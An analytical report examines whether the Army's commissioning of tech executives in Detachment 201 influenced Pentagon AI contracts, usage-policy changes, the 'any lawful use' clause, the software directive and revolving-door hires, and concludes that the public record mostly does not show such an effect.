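An event study of Detachment 201 could not settle whether the posts raised company value, because only three of the seven officers worked for listed companies when they joined: Palantir, Meta and Cloudflare. If a technology company's shares typically move about 2 percent a day for unrelated reasons, those movements add up to about 7 percent over twelve days (2 × √12). Averaging over three events reduces this noise to about 4 percent, which is still more than ten times the effect that Brown and Huang found.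 Because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of events, it would take about 1,300 events to bring it down to 0.19 percent, half the size of that effect. Israel also began bombing Iran on the day of the first ceremony, which moved defense shares. Anyone who wants direct evidence has to look at the companies' contract awards one by one.

All of these researchers measured benefits to companies, so they can't show whether the government gained control in return. If a lab dropped its ban on weapons work and then won a large contract, an event study would show the same gain from access as if the lab had given up nothing. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to record what companies conceded as well as what they received, for example by tracking changes in their terms of use or whether they took on projects they had previously refused.

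Cumming and colleagues found evidence that, in developed countries, contracts won through connections lowered the value of domestic companies and distorted their investment. They cite earlier research in which connected companies took on tasks that politicians wanted but that made little business sense, such as hiring workers they didn't need. That would be a mild form of government control. But a company's value would also fall if its managers chased government work for their own prestige, and its share price alone wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

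## What the companies and the Pentagon did before and after the appointments

A company's usage policies and contracts sometimes show what it conceded to the government, which its share price can't. Companies began loosening their limits on military work well before the Army commissioned any of their executives. The Pentagon also gave large contracts to companies with no commissioned executives.

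| Date | Change | Executive in a military or advisory post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses | None |
| June 2024 | OpenAI puts a former head of the National Security Agency on its board | None |
| November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to US defense agencies and contractors | None |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | None |
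| May 2025 | Pentagon raises the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract; Meta and Anduril announce their partnership | None |
| 13 June 2025 | Detachment 201's first four officers take the oath | |
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI wins a Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling | Weil, for three days |
| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI win agreements with the same ceiling | None |
| July 2025 | Army and Palantir agree on a $10 billion ceiling | Sankar, for about seven weeks |
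| December 2025 | Pentagon launches its AI platform with Google's Gemini | None |
| January 2026 | Pentagon strategy requires "any lawful use" terms | Applies to every lab |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and xAI agree to classified work | Weil at OpenAI; none at xAI |
| July 2026 | Army directive favors commercial software | Applies to every supplier |
| 30 September 2026 | Musk and Luckey join Project Meridian | |
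| November 2026 | OpenAI hires the former Army secretary | None |

### Companies loosened their limits first

OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses on 10 January 2024, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that week. Kevin Weil took his Army oath seventeen months later. Meta opened Llama to the military in November 2024, and Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons, in February 2025, according to Dubach.

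Meta announced the opening of Llama to military use seven months before Andrew Bosworth took the Army oath. The Next Web describes him as joining the Army while Meta was "actively opening" the model to military use, and the two events did overlap.

The commissions therefore can't have caused these changes. Google made much the same change as OpenAI and Meta, though none of its executives is known to have served in the unit. The government may still have influenced the changes, because a company that wants Pentagon business has a good reason to drop a ban on such work.

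### What the awards were worth

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, three days after the Army commissioned the company's chief product officer. The award looks suspicious at first, but the Pentagon legally committed only $1,999,998 that day, or 1 percent of the maximum.

By 31 March 2026 the total was still about $2 million, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, although the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year to June 2027. That is tiny compared with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13.1 billion, though public records may miss classified spending, and the agreement may have been worth more to the company as a way into later work.

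Other labs received almost identical awards. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO (2025)). Records for Anthropic and Google show that the office also committed $1,999,998 to each. A fourth company, AIQ Phase LLC, received the same amount, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). It must be xAI's contracting arm, since the other three labs are accounted for.

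The agreement numbers of the four awards end in 12, 13, 14 and 15, starting with OpenAI's. That suggests officials were handling them as a batch and that OpenAI's award came a month earlier because of paperwork. Weil had also joined the Army, while the award came from an office that served the whole Pentagon. It is hard to see how his commission could have helped OpenAI win it.

The award to xAI is also hard to explain as a reward for friendship with the administration. DefenseScoop noted at the time that Musk had recently fallen out with President Trump, and he had no Pentagon post. The simplest explanation is that the office wanted a contract with every leading American lab.

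The contracts also gave the labs much of the access that critics associate with the advisory posts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four labs agreed to help inform the Pentagon's AI strategy and give feedback on it. The Pentagon could brief them on military missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. Engineers and policy staff from the labs would join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations.

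These are formal channels, staffed by people whose job is to work with the Pentagon. Anthropic had one without having an officer in Detachment 201, and it still lost its standing seven months later. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that another part of the contracts, under which the labs forecast the risks of their own products, is a conflict of interest. Her objection would apply equally if no AI executive had joined the Army.

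### Palantir, Meta and SpaceX

Palantir had far more military business than the labs before its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, joined the reserve. The Next Web mentions an $823 million Army contract in connection with his commission, but that contract dates from 2021. The ceiling on Palantir's contract for Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025. A complaint to the inspector general that July put Palantir's past Pentagon awards at more than $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Faces Conflict of Interest Questions Over Army Innovation Picks*.

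The largest agreement came about seven weeks after Sankar took the oath, when the Army combined 75 existing Palantir contracts into one with a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be at most $1 billion a year. By Dubach's figures, governments provided about $2.4 billion of Palantir's $4.48 billion revenue in 2025, or 53.7 percent. The agreement could matter a great deal to the company, but the Army didn't promise to spend the full amount.

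Officials had probably started work on the agreement before Sankar became an officer, because seven weeks is a short time to conceive and negotiate a replacement for 75 others. Nobody has published the date talks began. Sankar had also known Pentagon officials for much longer than seven weeks, since he helped plan the unit. If he influenced the agreement, he more likely did so as a supplier than as an officer.

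The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 is evidence against the idea that an executive's commission gives the employer control over Pentagon decisions. Palantir had an executive in uniform, but the ban still disrupted its most prominent military product, Maven, which ran on Anthropic's Claude in classified systems, according to Lawfare. However, Palantir may not have objected to the ban, and it could switch to another model.

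Meta's military business runs mostly through Anduril. Anduril took over the Army's troubled headset program from Microsoft early in 2025 and announced its partnership with Meta about two weeks before Bosworth took the oath. In September the Army gave Anduril $159 million to prototype a new headset, and Meta is one of its partners. Bosworth oversees Meta's headset business, so the headset program is probably the closest match between an officer's civilian work and an Army purchase.

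But the Army also gave $195 million for a competing headset to Rivet, a smaller company with nobody in Detachment 201. If Bosworth's commission helped Anduril, it did not help enough for Anduril to beat Rivet.

SpaceX is different because Musk held a government post before Project Meridian. He was running the Department of Government Efficiency in April 2025, when the Space Force assigned SpaceX about $5.9 billion in future launches. United Launch Alliance, its older rival, received about $5.4 billion in the same round. SpaceX already launched more rockets than any other company, so one would expect it to receive a large share even without favoritism.

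Musk's AI company, xAI, also had Pentagon business before he joined Project Meridian. In January 2026, at a SpaceX site, Hegseth announced plans to use xAI's Grok on the Pentagon's networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. By early March, xAI had a deal for classified use, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Both came months before Musk's new post, so any comparison for that post has to start with awards made after September 2026.

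Military spending on AI was also rising overall. Dubach puts the Pentagon's AI budget at $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2025 and its request for AI and autonomous systems in 2026 at $13.4 billion. The two categories may not match exactly, but the increase is large enough that most AI suppliers could expect more business after June 2025, whether or not their executives held military posts.

### The work of the first officers

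The Army's reports on the unit's work name projects but not the officer who did each one. This matters because some subjects are awkward for one officer but not for another.

Placing software developers in operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which the Army uses to test new technology, mainly served the Army. Soldiers who can write their own programs may need fewer contractors. But they may also build on software that Palantir already supplies, which would benefit Palantir too. The work on recruiting technical people seems least likely to help any particular supplier.

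Counter-drone strategy is more awkward because OpenAI had been working with Anduril since late 2024 to connect its models to Anduril's data on drone threats, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). If Weil helped write the Army's counter-drone strategy before he left OpenAI, he was advising on a market that his employer had just entered. Bob McGrew had left OpenAI in 2024, so if he did the work, he had no such connection through OpenAI unless he still held shares.

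McGrew's conflict of interest could have come later, from the work on munitions supply chains and the Army's depots and arsenals. His new company, Arda, sells software for setting up factories, which is close to the problem the Army wanted the officers to solve. There is no evidence that he worked on those projects or that the Army buys Arda's software. A list of each officer's assignments would settle most of these questions without revealing secrets.

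Army spokesman Orlandon Howard told DefenseScoop that the officers are "legally barred from the vendor selection process." That rule would stop an officer from choosing Anduril's drone jammer over a competitor's, but not from helping to persuade the Army that it needs more jammers.

### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth issued three memos on 9 January 2026, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes for contractors. The strategy memo, which contained the Pentagon's most important demand on the labs, required the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military uses (Department of War, 2026). It also gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

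One current official told Defense One that the policy means the Pentagon, not its suppliers, should decide which lawful uses to allow and what safeguards to apply. That is a reasonable position for a military that answers to Congress and the courts. Amodei cited the government buying commercial data about Americans and using AI to analyze all of it as an example of what the law might miss.

The strategy also gave the labs things they wanted. It directed officials to make the newest models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a "primary procurement criterion" in future purchases. That favors companies that often release the best models. It also promised three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. But it required that outside companies be able to replace parts of a system without the main contractor's help, which should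 make it easier for the Pentagon to drop a supplier.

Palantir had reason to favor the "any lawful use" clause, because a lab's limits on its models also restrict companies that build military software with them. But the memo came from Hegseth's office, and the Army had barred Sankar from AI programs in his reserve role. No published document connects him or any other reserve officer to the clause.

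Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October 2026 the Pentagon's contracting policy director issued guidance on buying AI that supports Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That instruction came from the president, and the January strategy had already called for ways to measure a model's objectivity.

### What OpenAI agreed to

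OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" in February 2026 and negotiated technical safeguards in return, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the Pentagon directive calls only for an "appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level is appropriate.

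OpenAI also argued that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. The Decoder objects that a drone could send its data to an OpenAI model on a server and receive a targeting decision that no human would have to approve. An enemy can jam the signal, which might make such a weapon less practical, but the contract terms would still matter.

The amended agreement, dated 27 February, lets OpenAI place its engineers with the military to help officials use its system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. A section on "System Oversight" is completely redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received from Google's and xAI's agreements, although it was still waiting for some of their classified-network papers. OpenAI may therefore have obtained a protection that the others lacked,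 but outsiders can't know what the section contains.

What OpenAI refused is also disputed. One version of its contract asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline a military request (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement hours later. A separate paper shows that both sides agreed on 6 February to an expanded version with the same number, but it does not show which wording that version contained. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, though the documents came from the government.

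If the clause was in the signed contract, the government obtained an important concession from a lab one of whose executives was an Army officer. If OpenAI removed it, the company resisted a request while Weil was both its executive and the Army's adviser. That would count a little against government control, although striking a clause from a draft is much easier than refusing an ultimatum. Neither possibility shows that Weil's commission made a difference, and he was not known to have taken part in the negotiations.

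On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement allowed "lawful operational use", and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. The contracts could confirm this, but the Pentagon released almost no details, as Warren (2026) complained two months later in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*.

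On the day of that announcement, Weil was the only known executive from the eight companies in Detachment 201, and he had announced his departure from OpenAI two weeks earlier. Meta was not on the list, although its executive Bosworth was in the detachment. Companies therefore did not need a commissioned executive to gain access to classified networks. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes how Google supplied the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in December 2025.

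### The Army's preference for commercial software

On 22 July 2026, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll signed the policy that best fits the interests of the executives' companies. Under it, program managers are to look first for a commercial product, then for one they can adapt. Custom software should be "extremely rare", according to MeriTalk. Testers should accept the seller's data when feasible, and contracting officers should use the Army's large software agreements where they exist.

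Palantir has one of these agreements, so the directive could lead to more orders under the $10 billion arrangement that the Army signed in 2025, without officials having to reconsider the choice of Palantir each time. Companies that write custom software for the military stand to lose. Taxpayers could gain, because the Army has spent large sums on custom systems that worked poorly, but they could also pay more if the Army can't easily leave a commercial supplier.

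The idea is much older than Detachment 201. A 1994 law already required agencies to prefer commercial products where practical. Palantir sued the Army in 2016 for ignoring that law when planning an intelligence system, and won. In 2020, the Pentagon created the fast purchasing route that the directive makes mandatory. It made this the preferred route for software in March 2025, three months before the first commissions.

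Driscoll set out his own plans for buying in a more Silicon Valley style in October 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. In January 2026, Michael Obadal, the Army's second-ranking civilian, discussed a new software directive (Edwards, *Michael Obadal*, 2026). In February, Driscoll told weapons makers to "adapt and change or die" and warned that commercial giants new to defense could replace them (Bloomberg Government, *US Army Chief Warns Defense Firms to 'Adapt and Change or Die'*, 2026).

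Obadal had worked for Anduril before joining the Army's leadership. If one person brought a company's outlook into the directive, a full-time official who helped run the Army is a more plausible candidate than a reservist who worked fourteen days a year. The reserve officers could have encouraged Driscoll, who had recruited them and evidently admired their industry, but their influence isn't needed to explain how the policy developed.

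### Officials who went to the labs

People also move from the government to the labs. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board on 13 June 2024, as Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) reported. Weil took his oath exactly a year later. Nakasone also joined the board's safety and security committee, and OpenAI emphasized his experience defending computer networks.

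No official can use military law to tell Nakasone how to vote, and a director's legal duties are to the organization he helps govern. Someone worried about government control could still see him as a representative of the intelligence agencies inside the company. A board member can vote on the company's decisions, while a commissioned executive's commander can't. Unlike reservists, retired regular officers who draw a pension are also subject to military law all year.

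One could at least as easily see Nakasone's appointment as OpenAI buying access to government. He knew the officials who buy cybersecurity services and understood what they needed. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* criticized it as a revolving-door appointment. OpenAI had lifted its military ban five months earlier, so he did not cause that change, but he may have helped the company find government customers afterward. Alexis Bonnell, the technology chief of the Air Force's research laboratory, joined OpenAI in spring 2025 to work with public agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Alexis Bonnell Departs AFRL, Heads to OpenAI*.

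Driscoll's move to OpenAI raises harder questions because he was Army secretary when the Army commissioned the first seven executives, including one from OpenAI. He left in September 2026, and OpenAI announced on 2 November that it had hired him as senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position (The Straits Times, *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role*, 2026). According to Rai's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*, Driscoll will advise OpenAI's partners on changes to policy and strategy and look for areas where new AI abilities match military requirements.

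Driscoll's knowledge of how the Army writes requirements should be valuable to OpenAI, because companies in Emery and Faccio's study won more contracts from an agency after hiring people who had recently left it. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was continuing a trend of hiring significant officials to strengthen its government business.

Driscoll signed the software directive six weeks before he resigned and a little over three months before OpenAI announced his job. If he was already discussing work with OpenAI in July, ethics officials would have had to decide whether he could sign a policy that favored commercial software companies. There is no evidence that he was discussing a job then. The most important missing fact is when he first discussed one with the company, and OpenAI has not announced that date.

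He is unlikely to be enforcing Hegseth's wishes inside OpenAI, because he reportedly left after clashing with Hegseth over promotions and the scale of the Pentagon's modernization. That quarrel may also reduce the access OpenAI gained by hiring him. Federal law generally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, although they may advise their new employer privately. OpenAI would still have his knowledge of the Army after the quarrel and the lobbying ban no longer mattered.

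In August 2025, Anthropic tried something similar on a larger scale, creating a council on national security that included former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan, former CIA deputy director David Cohen, and former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester. These members were well connected and could tell Anthropic what the government would expect of it.

Six months later Hegseth cut Anthropic off. If the council was meant to protect the company, it failed when Anthropic most needed it. Any influence the government had through the council also did not persuade Anthropic to accept Hegseth's clause. The council may still have helped in ways that nobody can see, for example by explaining how to sell to intelligence agencies. But its members were advisers without power over either side, and as one would expect, they seem to have mattered little in a serious dispute.

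### Which changes pass the test

The public record does not establish that an advisory post led either the companies or the Pentagon to benefit the other in a way it otherwise would not have. Several changes came too early to have resulted from a post, or companies without a post received the same treatment. For other changes, there is too little evidence to decide.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
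| OpenAI, Meta and Google allow more military uses | Fails | All three acted before June 2025 |
| OpenAI's $200 million agreement | Fails | Three labs without officers received the same terms |
| "Any lawful use" language | Fails | Hegseth imposed it on every lab |
| OpenAI's classified agreement | Fails | xAI agreed to classified use in the same weeks without a post |
| Headset award to Anduril, Meta's partner | Probably fails | A rival without an officer received more |
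| Palantir's $10 billion Army agreement | Lacks evidence | No public date for the start of talks |
| Army strategies for drones and autonomous systems | Lacks evidence | The Army has not said which officers advised or what changed |
| Army software directive | Lacks evidence | Its main ideas came earlier, but its drafts are not public |
| New SpaceX or Anduril business from Project Meridian | Too early | The panel has not reported |

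A failure means only that the post was not the cause. The government still exercises power through the "any lawful use" clause, and hiring Driscoll may still give OpenAI unusual influence.

The Palantir agreement would be the easiest of the open cases to settle. If the Army's records show that officials were planning the consolidation in 2024, Sankar's commission played no part in it. If they show the idea first came up after June 2025, investigators would need to know whether Sankar discussed it with anyone in uniform and whether the Army considered splitting the work among several suppliers.

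The strategies for drones and autonomous systems would take more work to investigate. Investigators would have to compare drafts from before and after the officers contributed, and check whether any new passage helped a company that an officer worked for or owned shares in. Counter-drone work during the ten months when Weil held both jobs deserves the closest look, because of OpenAI's partnership with Anduril.
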